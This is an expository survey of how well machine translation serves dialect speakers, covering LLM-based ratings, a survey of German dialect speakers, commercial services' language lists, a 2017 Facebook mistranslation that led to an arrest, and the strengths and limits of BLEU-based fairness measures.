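GPT-5 rated the translations for dialectness, and no native speakers took part. The prompt told it to disregard fluency and accuracy, so the 4.80 does not measure translation quality. The ratings also took account of regional words, which the training data supplied. The researchers had expanded about 3,000 sentences to 57,600, largely by replacing MSA words with dialect words from a list. An MSA sentence with a few Egyptian words might score well but sound odd in Cairo. NLLB's score of 1.0 on all five dialects tested is surprising, because in Meta's own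 tests it produced at least some Levantine when given the right label. The researchers describe their ratings as exploratory and leave a study with native speakers to future work.

Finding individual errors is harder for a model than giving an overall score. In the AlexandriaX competition, El Mekki and colleagues asked teams to build systems that mark the errors in dialect translations and sort them into the six LQM levels. The test had 145 items in five dialects, and a score of 100 would mean perfect agreement with the human annotators. The best system scored 49.8 and the organisers' baseline scored 24.3. Even the best system is not accurate enough to replace human annotators, although the annotators also often disagree with each other about exactly where an error starts and ends.

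A weak judge can do more damage when developers train on its ratings. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere trained a translation model in five steps, one of which rewarded translations that a language model rated highly. This step improved accuracy in some respects but made translation worse in a few languages with little data, because the judge was weak in them. The average quality score fell only from 80.1% to 80.0%, so it would not have revealed the damage on its own. Cohere needed another round of training aimed at the affected languages to repair it. These languages were not dialects, but a judge that is weak in Mauritanian Arabic or Low German could cause the same harm, and developers without native speakers to consult might not notice.

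## Speakers' reports and the varieties that products offer

Ratings by native speakers can show how good a translation is, but not whether dialect speakers want one. Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) asked speakers of German dialects that question in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*. Respondents generally preferred tools that understand their dialect to tools that write or speak it.

### A survey of German dialect speakers

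The online questionnaire ran for three weeks in autumn 2023. It reached 441 people, of whom 327 spoke a dialect and completed it. Of their dialects, 72% come from Germany, 14% from Switzerland and 6% from Austria. The researchers included Low German among the dialects. Two thirds of the respondents write their dialect at least occasionally, most often in text messages.

Respondents rated how useful each of 13 possible tools would be for their dialect, on a scale from 1 (useless) to 5 (useful). The table gives the average ratings for the tools that come in two versions.

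| Tool | Accepts dialect | Produces dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant, such as Siri | 3.75 | 3.14 |
| Chatbot | 3.29 | 2.76 |
| Translation from or into Standard German | 3.17 | 2.71 |
| Translation from or into another language | 2.73 | 2.39 |

In every row, the version that accepts dialect input rates higher. Among respondents, 71% wanted assistants that understand their dialect, 48% wanted assistants that answer in it, and 52% wanted translation from the dialect into Standard German. The paper's text lists translation from the dialect into a foreign language as the least popular of the four translation options, with 25% in favour. Its averages put translation from a foreign language into the dialect last, so the text may have swapped the two.

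Some respondents said a machine would not get their dialect right. Others objected to spellcheckers because they want their writing to show how people talk in their town, and 65% opposed any standard spelling for their dialect. Standardisation is therefore unlikely to remove the problem that free spelling causes for BLEU, at least in most of the German-speaking area.

Low German is the exception. It already has several spelling systems, and its speakers were much more interested in translation into their own variety.

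| Average rating | Low German (58 people) | Other German and Austrian (191) | Swiss (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect into Standard German | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Standard German into dialect | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Dialect into another language | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Another language into dialect | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| A standard spelling for the dialect | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Swiss respondents rated translation out of the dialect almost a point higher than translation into it, while Low German speakers rated the two almost equally. The varieties' different social positions may explain this. Swiss German has high prestige and nearly everyone around its speakers uses it, so it hardly needs software to survive. Low German is losing speakers, and its respondents agreed more strongly than the Swiss that language technology would make their variety attractive to young people (4.3 against 2.7).

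Some of the difference also comes from who answered the survey. About 70% of the Low German respondents take part in efforts to preserve their dialect, compared with about 30% of the other Germans and Austrians. Across the whole survey, these activists rated translation into the dialect about half a point higher than other respondents did. The larger share of activists would explain only about 0.2 points of Low German's one-point lead in that direction.

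### What a self-selected sample can show

The researchers shared the questionnaire through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, and anyone interested could answer. People with strong feelings about dialect were probably more likely to answer. The 71% is therefore not an estimate of the share of dialect speakers who want such an assistant, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for it.

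Comparisons between two tools are more reliable because the same people rated both. An enthusiast would tend to rate everything higher, which leaves the order of the tools much the same. Activists favoured dialect output more than other respondents did, so having too many of them in the sample should make the preference for dialect input look weaker than it is. Without the activists, the lead of assistants that understand dialect over those that answer in it does grow, from 0.6 to 0.8 points.

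Two other limits are harder to correct for. Blaschke and colleagues asked respondents whether a tool would be useful, but not whether they would use it. They also wrote the questionnaire in Standard German, so everyone who answered could read that variety and had little to gain from a translation into dialect.

This makes it risky to apply the results to Arabic, Malay or Swahili. Someone in rural Morocco who left school early may read MSA with difficulty, and might find output in Moroccan Arabic much more useful. A 2022 survey of 37 creole speakers, which Blaschke and colleagues summarise, similarly found that people who were also highly proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in tools for their creole. Reading ability cannot fully explain interest in these tools, though. In a survey of 1,224 speakers of Alsatian, a group of German dialects in France, more people found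 machine translation desirable than not.

### The varieties on the companies' lists

Two of the three best-known commercial services publish language lists, so readers can check directly which varieties they offer. The table uses DeepL's *Languages supported* as of October 2026 and Microsoft's list for Translator as of March 2026.

| Variety | DeepL | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | one entry | one entry |
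| Arabic dialects | none | none |
| German | source and target | source and target |
| Swiss German | "German (Swiss)", target only | none |
| Low German | none | none |
| Malay | one entry | one entry |
| Swahili | one entry | one entry |

Neither company has a separate entry for Vernacular Malay, Moluccan Malay or Congolese Swahili, although Microsoft offers Klingon, the invented language of *Star Trek*, in two scripts.

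DeepL has a single entry for "Arabic", which its *Available languages* specifies as MSA in both directions. When DeepL announced the addition of Arabic, it mentioned the many spoken dialects and promised access for more than 400 million Arabic speakers. That figure includes people who normally speak dialects that DeepL does not claim to translate.

DeepL's Swiss entry could mean either Swiss Standard German or the dialect. Swiss Standard German differs from Germany's standard in some vocabulary and in writing *ss* for *ß*. The entry's code, DE-CH, normally refers to this standard. In a July 2026 article on the launch, DeepL compared the difference to the one between British and American English, which also fits the standard. But in the same article it described the new option as the variant most Swiss people actually use, which fits the dialect better. As a source language, DeepL offers only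 "German".

Google Translate has grown the most since the 2023 audit. It went from 133 to 243 languages in June 2024, according to heise online's *110 new languages on Google Translate, including Southern Franconian*. The additions include Hunsrückisch, a regional variety of German spoken in southern Brazil. They also include Jawi, as The Star's *Over 100 new languages are being added to Google Translate* (2024) reported, but Jawi is Malay written in Arabic script, not a separate vernacular. By April 2026 the total had reached almost 250, according to Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026). The article does not list the languages, so it does not show which of the dialects discussed here are covered. Yao, a Google vice president, also writes that Translate supports 95% of the world's population. The article does not explain the calculation, but a figure that high presumably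 counts Tunisians as covered because Translate offers Arabic.

Google's products also differ in how many languages they support. Google Cloud's *Translate text* lists 189 for a model in its paid service, far fewer than the free app offers.

DeepL expanded later and faster. Luxtoday's *Luxembourgish has been added to DeepL* (January 2026) reported that DeepL had added more than 80 languages, for a total of over 100. The additions include Lombard and Sicilian, which many Italians call dialects. In its own account of the expansion, DeepL says much of the push came from staff who deal with customers, and that the work began with about 30 languages important to its business. That approach puts dialects at a disadvantage, because companies that buy translations can usually reach dialect speakers in the standard variety.

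Microsoft, by contrast, may have dropped Levantine Arabic. In 2024, its page *What languages does Translator support?* listed the dialect, but the 2026 list does not include it. The two pages may describe different products, so the omission does not prove that Microsoft withdrew support.

### Why a listing does not establish quality

A list of supported languages shows which ones the user can select, but not how often the translations are right. The Helsinki model for Bantu languages, for example, had an entry for Swahili but could barely translate into it.

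Companies also support some languages less fully than others. DeepL customers can use a glossary to set how particular terms are translated in Arabic and German, but not in Malay or Swahili. DeepL labelled Luxembourgish a beta, or unfinished version, when it added the language.

A system may also translate a dialect that its list leaves out. Judging by the 2023 audit, a user who pastes Egyptian text into a service that offers only "Arabic" will often get understandable English. The missing entry matters far more for translation into Egyptian, because the user has no way to request it.

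General language models may weaken that restriction. Since 2026, Microsoft has let customers choose, for each request, between the older kind of translation model and a language model. Yao writes that Google now uses its Gemini models in Translate, and that users can give the app extra context and receive alternatives. If that context can include "as people say it in Cairo", the app's translations might improve, as GPT-4.1-mini's did on the MADAR phrases when the prompt named the dialect. Neither company's page gives test results for this.

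### A mistranslated greeting

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. It showed him beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with a caption in Arabic wishing people a good morning. Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reported that officers connected the words with the bulldozer because attackers had used such vehicles before, and that they discovered the mistake while questioning the man. A police spokeswoman confirmed to Magid that officers had arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him soon afterwards. The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, but police would neither confirm nor deny its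 account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, records that a Facebook engineering manager apologised for an error in the company's translation systems.

Whether dialect caused the error is less certain. Magid calls the greeting colloquial and notes that a single letter separates it from "hurt them". Readers of a linguistics blog discussed the exact word under Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). It means roughly "may He make them spend the morning", and they took it as short for a common spoken blessing. They offered several explanations for the translation:

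- The system may have had little colloquial text to learn from, and so replaced the unfamiliar word with a similar one, such as "slaughter them" or "afflict them".
- It may have picked a rare dictionary meaning of the same verb, "to attack in the morning", which one commenter had never met in spoken Arabic.

Outsiders guess that the system did not recognize the spoken word in the first case, and that in the second it gave a spoken word a meaning found only in formal dictionaries. If they are right, dialect played a part in both. Facebook's apology did not explain the cause, and automatic translation also makes mistakes of this kind in standard varieties.

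The case proves that a translation error can contribute to an arrest when nobody checks it, but not how often this happens or whether dialect speakers face a higher risk. That would require counting serious errors in comparable samples of dialect and MSA posts. A BLEU score would not help much, since a system can get a good score on a thousand sentences and still translate one greeting as a threat.

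Later reports from the United States describe more serious consequences but are weaker evidence about dialect. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* reports that a machine changed every "I" to "we" in an Afghan woman's asylum statement, and that her application failed. Another applicant had described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but is also a colloquial Spanish term for one's father. This is everyday speech, but the group doesn't tie it to a particular dialect. One of the group's Afghan translators told People of Color in Tech (2023) that translation tools struggled with words for some relatives in dialects of Dari, though this was a general observation about asylum work, not a documented case. The group also provides human translators, so it has an interest in showing that machines fail.

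### Which direction matters more

The German dialect speakers surveyed mostly want tools that accept dialect as input and have less interest in tools that produce it. Translation systems are also better at translating from dialect than into it. For most respondents, the very low BLEU scores for translation into dialect therefore matter less than the smaller gap in translation out of it. Low German speakers have reason to care about both directions.

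Translation research also concentrates on tools that these speakers rated fairly low. Most of the tests pair a dialect with English, but among the 13 tools in the survey, translation from the dialect into another language ranked tenth and translation from another language into the dialect ranked twelfth. Translation from the dialect into Standard German, which Honnet and colleagues tested on Swiss German in 2017, ranked fifth. The top three tools all take spoken dialect as input, and a BLEU score on written sentences does not measure how well they recognise speech.

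The Palestinian worker did not ask for a translation of his post. Other people translated it, and he was arrested because of the error. A survey of users would miss this reason to care about translation out of the dialect. German respondents showed little interest in translation from their dialect into foreign languages, but strangers can translate their messages whether they want it or not.

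## Using BLEU differences to measure fairness

To compare how evenly two systems serve dialect speakers, researchers have to reduce each system's scores to one number. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same systems differently. The result also depends on whether the scores are comparable, and for translation into a dialect they usually aren't.

### Measures of inequality

The simplest measure is the difference in points. In the 2023 audit, Google scored 47.6 from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) into English and 36.4 from Egyptian, a difference of 11.2 points and a score ratio of 76%. For DIALECTBENCH, Faisal and colleagues define a relative gap between a baseline variety $u$ and another variety $v$:

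$$G(u,v) = \frac{S(u) - S(v)}{S(u)}$$

Here $S$ is the system's score. The relative gap for Egyptian is 24%, which is simply what the score ratio leaves over.

Faisal and colleagues average the relative gaps of a language's varieties to describe the language as a whole. As printed, their formula includes the standard variety, whose gap with itself is zero. This makes languages with few dialects look more equal than they are. Swahili has only two varieties in the audit, so Google's gap of 29% for Congolese Swahili would become an average of 15% for the language. The Arabic average would fall only from 30% to 28%.

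The formula also gives misleading results with pseudo-references, because the standard variety then scores 100 by definition. The Riyadh score of 43.1 in DIALECTBENCH would become a gap of 57%, even if the English translations from Riyadh Arabic and MSA were equally good.

Other measures describe the spread of all the scores. Kumar, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation into Low-resource Language Varieties*, trained systems to translate from English into the Arabic of Doha, Beirut, Rabat and Tunis. They suggest the standard deviation, or the difference between the highest and lowest scores, as a simple measure of unfairness. They also use the generalised entropy index, which comes from research on economic inequality:

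$$E = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (b_i/\mu)^{\alpha} - 1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of people, $b_i$ is the benefit that person $i$ receives, and $\mu$ is the average benefit. Kumar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2, which makes the index half the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. If two dialects score 40 and 20, the mean is 30, the standard deviation is 10 and the index is 0.056. If they score 4 and 2, the standard deviation drops to 1 but the index is still 0.056.

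The index can separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. However, Kumar and colleagues set each speaker's benefit to the BLEU score of their dialect, so inequality within a dialect is always zero. For example, a Tunisian who uses many French words counts as being served as well as one who writes close to MSA.

The measured inequality also depends on how the varieties are weighted. If MSA and the four dialects count equally, the formula gives 0.81 for a system that always writes MSA and 0.16 for the best system in the paper. The published figures are 0.037 and 0.016, presumably because the researchers weighted the varieties by population. The systems rank in the same order either way, but inequality falls by four fifths with equal weights and by little more than half in the published figures.

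Another option is to look only at the dialect with the lowest BLEU score. Kumar and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls to support narrowing gaps, but Rawls's difference principle allows an inequality that improves the position of the worst-off, so the lowest score fits it better than the standard deviation does.

### Weighting by speakers

Counting every dialect equally gives a speaker of a small dialect more influence on the result than a speaker of a large one. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, make this choice explicit. They define the utility $u_l$ of a technology for language $l$ as its score divided by the best possible score, and then calculate a weighted average:

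$$M_\tau = \sum_l d_l\, u_l, \qquad d_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_k n_k^{\tau}}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of speakers of language $l$. With $\tau = 0$ every language counts equally, and with $\tau = 1$ every speaker counts equally. The table shows this weighting for three Arabic dialects, using rounded national populations of 110 million for Egypt, 12 million for Tunisia and 5 million for Oman. The last two columns give the weighted average BLEU for translation into English.

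| τ | Weight of Egyptian | Weight of Tunisian | Weight of Omani | Google | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 21% | 14% | 33.8 | 38.1 |
| 1 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Google's disadvantage shrinks from 4.8 to 3.5 points as Egyptian is given more weight, because Tunisian, its weakest dialect here, counts for less. The weights also affect priorities, since a ten-point improvement in Tunisian raises the average by 3.3 points when dialects count equally but by 0.9 when they are weighted by number of speakers. Blasi and colleagues found the same tension between languages, where weighting by speakers directs effort towards Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology already serves fairly well.

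A weighted average measures how good the service is overall, not how equal it is. A company could raise it by improving Egyptian and leaving Tunisian unchanged. Faisal and colleagues warn that the population-weighted average can mislead on its own and that a plain average can hide extreme scores, so they report both, along with the lowest score and the standard deviation.

### The same scores under different measures

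The next table applies several measures to the audit's BLEU scores for translation from Arabic into English, weighting every variety equally. The test sentences differ between countries, so the table is more useful for comparing the measures than for judging the systems.

| Measure | Google | NLLB (600M) | OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA minus the average of the 15 dialects | 14.4 | 5.5 | 15.9 |
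| Average relative gap of the dialects | 30% | 13% | 61% |
| Highest minus lowest score, with MSA | 30.4 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation, with MSA | 8.7 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Standard deviation, dialects only | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Entropy index, with MSA | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.105 |
| Entropy index, dialects only | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.060 |
| Score of the worst-served dialect | 17.3 | 29.8 | 6.2 |

NLLB comes first on all but one of these measures. Google's scores are more equal than OPUS-MT's by the difference from MSA, the relative gap and the entropy index, but less equal by the range and the standard deviation. Among the dialects alone, OPUS-MT has the smallest standard deviation of the three systems and would count as the fairest.

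That result is hard to accept because OPUS-MT scores 20.1 on Omani, its best dialect, which is about the same as Google's score on Moroccan, Google's second-worst. The OPUS-MT scores lie close together mainly because nearly all of them are low. Relative measures correct for this by dividing by the average or by the MSA score, but they can make a small difference between two very low scores look like a serious inequality.

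### Equality through shared failure

Swahili shows how far a measure of equality can depart from the quality of the service. Kantharuban and colleagues report these scores for translation into English:

| | Google | NLLB (600M) | OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal Swahili | 50.15 | 41.79 | 2.52 |
| Congolese Swahili | 35.40 | 34.11 | 2.84 |
| Difference | 14.75 | 7.68 | −0.32 |
| Relative gap | 29% | 18% | −13% |
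| Entropy index | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

OPUS-MT is useless for speakers of both varieties, but it is the most equal system by the difference in points and the entropy index, and it even favours the dialect by the relative gap. Only the systems' lowest scores show this failure, with 2.52 for OPUS-MT against 34.11 and 35.40 for the others. Philosophers raise the same problem in the levelling-down objection to equality, which is that a gap can close because the better-off lose, without any gain for the worse-off.

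The choice between Google and NLLB is less obvious. Google's gap is almost twice as large in BLEU points, but a Congolese user would do slightly better with Google, or about equally well given how small the test probably was. Choosing NLLB for its smaller gap would lower the score for coastal speakers by eight points without raising it for Congolese speakers.

A system's scores can also become less equal across dialects while every dialect improves. The MSA-only system that Kumar and colleagues tested scored between 1.3 and 3.7 on the four dialects, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Their best system scored 20.1 for Doha, 8.1 for Beirut, 7.4 for Rabat and 4.6 for Tunis. The standard deviation rose to 5.9, and the entropy index more than doubled, from 0.08 to 0.18. When the calculation includes MSA, both measures fall instead, so the best system looks fairer.

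### Conditions for reading a gap as unequal service

Suppose that a system scores 35 on the standard variety and 25 on a dialect. This shows that dialect speakers get a worse service only if

1. the test sentences have the same content in both varieties,
2. both outputs are scored against the same references,
3. BLEU is an equally valid measure of quality for both, and
4. a difference in points means the same at different levels of the scale.

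Test designers can control the first two conditions. The third requires human ratings of translations from or into both varieties. The fourth is the least studied. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, compared metrics with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of systems. They estimate that when two systems differ by 2.3 BLEU points, the higher-scoring one is also the one human raters judge better 80% of the time, and that no BLEU difference reaches 90%. They lacked the data to determine whether a step from 20 to 21 is as reliable as one from 60 to 61.

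These figures apply to two systems translating the same text. A dialect gap involves one system translating two texts, or one text into two varieties, so the 2.3 points cannot serve as a threshold for a gap that users would notice.

Blasi and colleagues also warn that the relation between a score and real usefulness may not be linear. On Google's own system, Jordanian scores about ten points below MSA (37.9 against 47.6), and Lebanese about ten points below Egyptian (26.8 against 36.4). According to Google's published scale, the Jordanian translations are still understandable, while the Lebanese ones give only the gist. The same difference in points could therefore be a minor annoyance for Jordanian speakers but a serious obstacle for Lebanese speakers.

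One could instead count the dialects that reach a useful BLEU score. If that score is 30, Google reaches it for 11 of the 15 Arabic dialects, NLLB for 14 and OPUS-MT for none. But the result depends on the cut-off. Algerian misses it by only a quarter of a point on NLLB, and Google's scale for interpreting BLEU has no special authority for Arabic.

### Translation out of the dialect

A good same-content test can largely meet the first three conditions when the output is English. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020) applied the same principle to whole languages in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*. They trained systems on parliamentary speeches in 21 European languages and tested them on the same 2,000 sentences. Translation into English scored 50.6 from Spanish and 37.6 from Lithuanian. Because the English references were identical, they could conclude that Lithuanian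 was harder to translate from.

The same reasoning applies to a dialect and its standard variety. In CODET, Coastal and Congolese Swahili have the same content and English references, but the smallest NLLB model scores 28.5 on Coastal and 17.5 on Congolese. On Google's scale, this 11-point gap is the difference between a translation that gives the gist and one that may not. This is about as strong as BLEU evidence of unequal service can be without human ratings.

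Even a same-content test can understate a gap if the dialect text is too close to the standard. It can also favour the variety from which the references were translated. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 11 points, but it could explain one of two or three.

Claims that one system is fairer than another require more care. Kocmi and colleagues found that when two systems were versions of the same model, a two-point BLEU advantage matched human raters' judgments about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems, it did so only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They conclude that researchers should never use BLEU to compare unrelated systems, which would rule out using it to compare Google with NLLB.

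That rule seems too strict for differences as large as NLLB's 15-point lead on Moroccan, which the audit's similarity measure also supports. But it is a good reason to ignore small differences, such as Google's 1.3-point lead on Congolese Swahili.

### Translation into the dialect

For translation into a dialect, the second condition fails because each variety needs its own reference. *XQ-MEval* (2026) measures how much this matters between standard languages. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into correct translations of 102 English sentences into nine languages, and native speakers checked the errors, so the study could compare translations with exactly the same number of errors. The standard deviation of spBLEU between languages was 1.5% of the average score with one error per sentence and 10% with five. Scores therefore vary most between languages when translations are poor, as they often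 are for dialects. The real effect may be larger, because the test translations were copies of the reference with errors added and contained no harmless differences in wording or spelling.

Different references can even reverse a conclusion. In the experiment by Bugliarello and colleagues, translation into English averaged 43.5 BLEU and translation from English 38.7, which suggests that translation into English is easier. They also calculated how much the source sentence helps a model to predict the translation:

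$$\text{XMI}(S \to T) = H_{\text{LM}}(T) - H_{\text{MT}}(T \mid S)$$

The measure is a language model's uncertainty about the target sentence without the source text, minus the translation model's uncertainty with it, both in bits. A larger difference means that the translation model has extracted more information from the source. The order reverses by this measure, which averages 96.9 bits into English and 102.1 from English. For Finnish, BLEU falls from 38.2 into English to 30.5 from English, while the information rises from 92.1 to 98.0 bits.

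This approach could in principle suit dialects without fixed spelling. If nothing in the English sentence predicts whether a writer will choose *wäge* or *wäg*, that uncertainty enters both terms and roughly cancels. But Bugliarello and colleagues tested the approach only on standard languages, and it needs the model's probabilities, which commercial translation services do not normally provide.

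Kumar and colleagues tested a system trained only on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). It scored 21.2 BLEU against MSA references and 1.3 against Tunisian ones. If the researchers used the same MADAR test sentences for both varieties, the system's output was identical and the whole difference of 19.9 points came from the change of reference. The lower score correctly shows that a Tunisian who wants Tunisian Arabic will not get it, but it does not show that the translation is less accurate.

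A low BLEU score for translation into a dialect can reflect the wrong meaning, the wrong variety or only a different spelling, and each has a different remedy. Kumar and colleagues' best system scored only 8 into Beirut Arabic, which counts as almost useless on Google's scale, yet native speakers found most of its translations fluent and faithful to most of the content.

Researchers could partly correct for this by having a second person translate the test set and scoring that translation against the first. If the second translation scored 50 in Standard German and 20 in Swiss German, a system with scores of 40 and 15 would reach 80% and 75% of the human level, even though its Swiss German score would be 38% of its Standard German score. This method requires another human translation for every dialect, and the result depends on how similarly the two translators spell.

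*XQ-MEval* proposes a different correction. For each language, it subtracts the average score from a metric's result and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated from translations with known numbers of errors. Across all nine languages, this modestly raised COMET's agreement with the known quality of individual translations, from 0.42 to 0.48. To apply the method to a dialect, researchers would need native speakers to check a set of such translations.

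### Choices that no score settles

Even a perfect metric would not settle whether an accurate translation into the standard variety is a failure. Kumar and colleagues treat BLEU as the benefit a user receives, so by their measure a Tunisian who gets a flawless MSA translation receives almost no benefit. That is plainly wrong for someone who reads MSA easily and wants to understand an English letter, but it may be nearly right for someone with little schooling or a company that wants its advertisement to sound Tunisian. The German dialect speakers surveyed cared less about dialect output, but all of them could read standard German.

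Standard output may also be harmful in itself. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that having to hide their natural way of speaking to use a system harms speakers' mental health and sense of identity. If so, an accurate answer in MSA would still do harm that no measure of accuracy would capture.

Using Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) as the baseline is also a judgement. Many people grow up speaking Standard German, so a BLEU gap between it and Swiss German partly reflects a difference in how well a system serves two groups of speakers. MSA is nobody's first language, so the gap between it and Egyptian Arabic reflects how much translation quality people lose when they write as they speak. This loss most affects people who cannot switch to MSA.

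Comparing speakers of different dialects requires a dialect as the baseline instead of MSA, and this can change the order of systems. The Tunisian score is 36% of the MSA score on Google, 70% on NLLB and 24% on OPUS-MT. It is 47%, 79% and 69% of the Egyptian score, which moves OPUS-MT from last place to second. The MSA baseline suits the question of whether people can safely write in dialect, and the Egyptian baseline suits the question of whether Tunisians get a worse service than Egyptians. Faisal and colleagues need a baseline for every cluster, and they state that choosing a variety as the baseline does not make it superior.

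BLEU also scores errors without regard to the harm they cause. A mistranslated menu does a tourist little harm, but the Palestinian worker whose greeting Facebook mistranslated was arrested. Kantharuban and colleagues mention automated emergency and medical phone lines, where a system that fails on a dialect can delay care. Often neither side can spot the error, because the writer cannot read the English translation and the reader has no reason to doubt a fluent sentence. Two dialects with equal scores can therefore carry different risks if speakers of one depend on translation for asylum claims and speakers of the other use it for holiday bookings.

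Finally, BLEU can document a gap in service, but whether the gap is unfair depends on what the provider owed dialect speakers and could have done for them. A volunteer project with no Moluccan Malay text has not obviously wronged speakers of that dialect. The charge of unfairness is stronger against a public office that requires people to use a system, or a company that counts dialect speakers among the people it serves but tests only the standard variety.

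### Reasons to keep BLEU

Despite these problems, BLEU has practical advantages that matter especially for dialects. It costs almost nothing to run once the references exist. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) concludes that automatic metrics are an inadequate substitute for human evaluation, but calls them indispensable because human evaluation is much slower and more expensive. For a test like MADAR, human evaluation would mean recruiting raters in 25 cities for every new version of a system.

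BLEU is also repeatable. Anyone who uses the same outputs, references and SacreBLEU settings gets the same score, while human ratings vary from person to person. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that because automatic metrics vary less, they can often detect a difference between two systems where a human evaluation cannot. BLEU is consistently wrong when the references are in the wrong variety, but its errors are easy to trace to particular words. It is much harder to find out why a neural metric gave a low score to a sentence in Tunisian.

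Newer metrics are not clearly more consistent across languages than BLEU. In *XQ-MEval*, at five errors per sentence, the spread in scores between languages was 10% of the average score for spBLEU, 8% for COMET, 16% for chrF and 29% for xCOMET, a later version of COMET. These percentages depend partly on where each metric's scale starts, and they cover no dialects, but they give little reason to expect that replacing BLEU would remove this inconsistency.

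Comparison with older results is another reason to use BLEU, since nearly all translation papers reported it until recently. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes these scores as a valuable record of progress and notes that BLEU is good at identifying poor translations and large improvements. Much of the dialect gap is that large. A rise from 11 to 28 on the Tunis phrases would be hard to dismiss as noise, as long as the system had not trained on them.

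BLEU is most useful for measuring fairness when a developer follows one system over time. The references for each dialect stay the same, so their peculiarities affect every version alike, and Kocmi and colleagues found BLEU most reliable for comparing successive versions of one model. If developers published the score for every dialect with each release, instead of one average, Tunisian speakers could see whether an update had improved translation from Tunisian or only from MSA.
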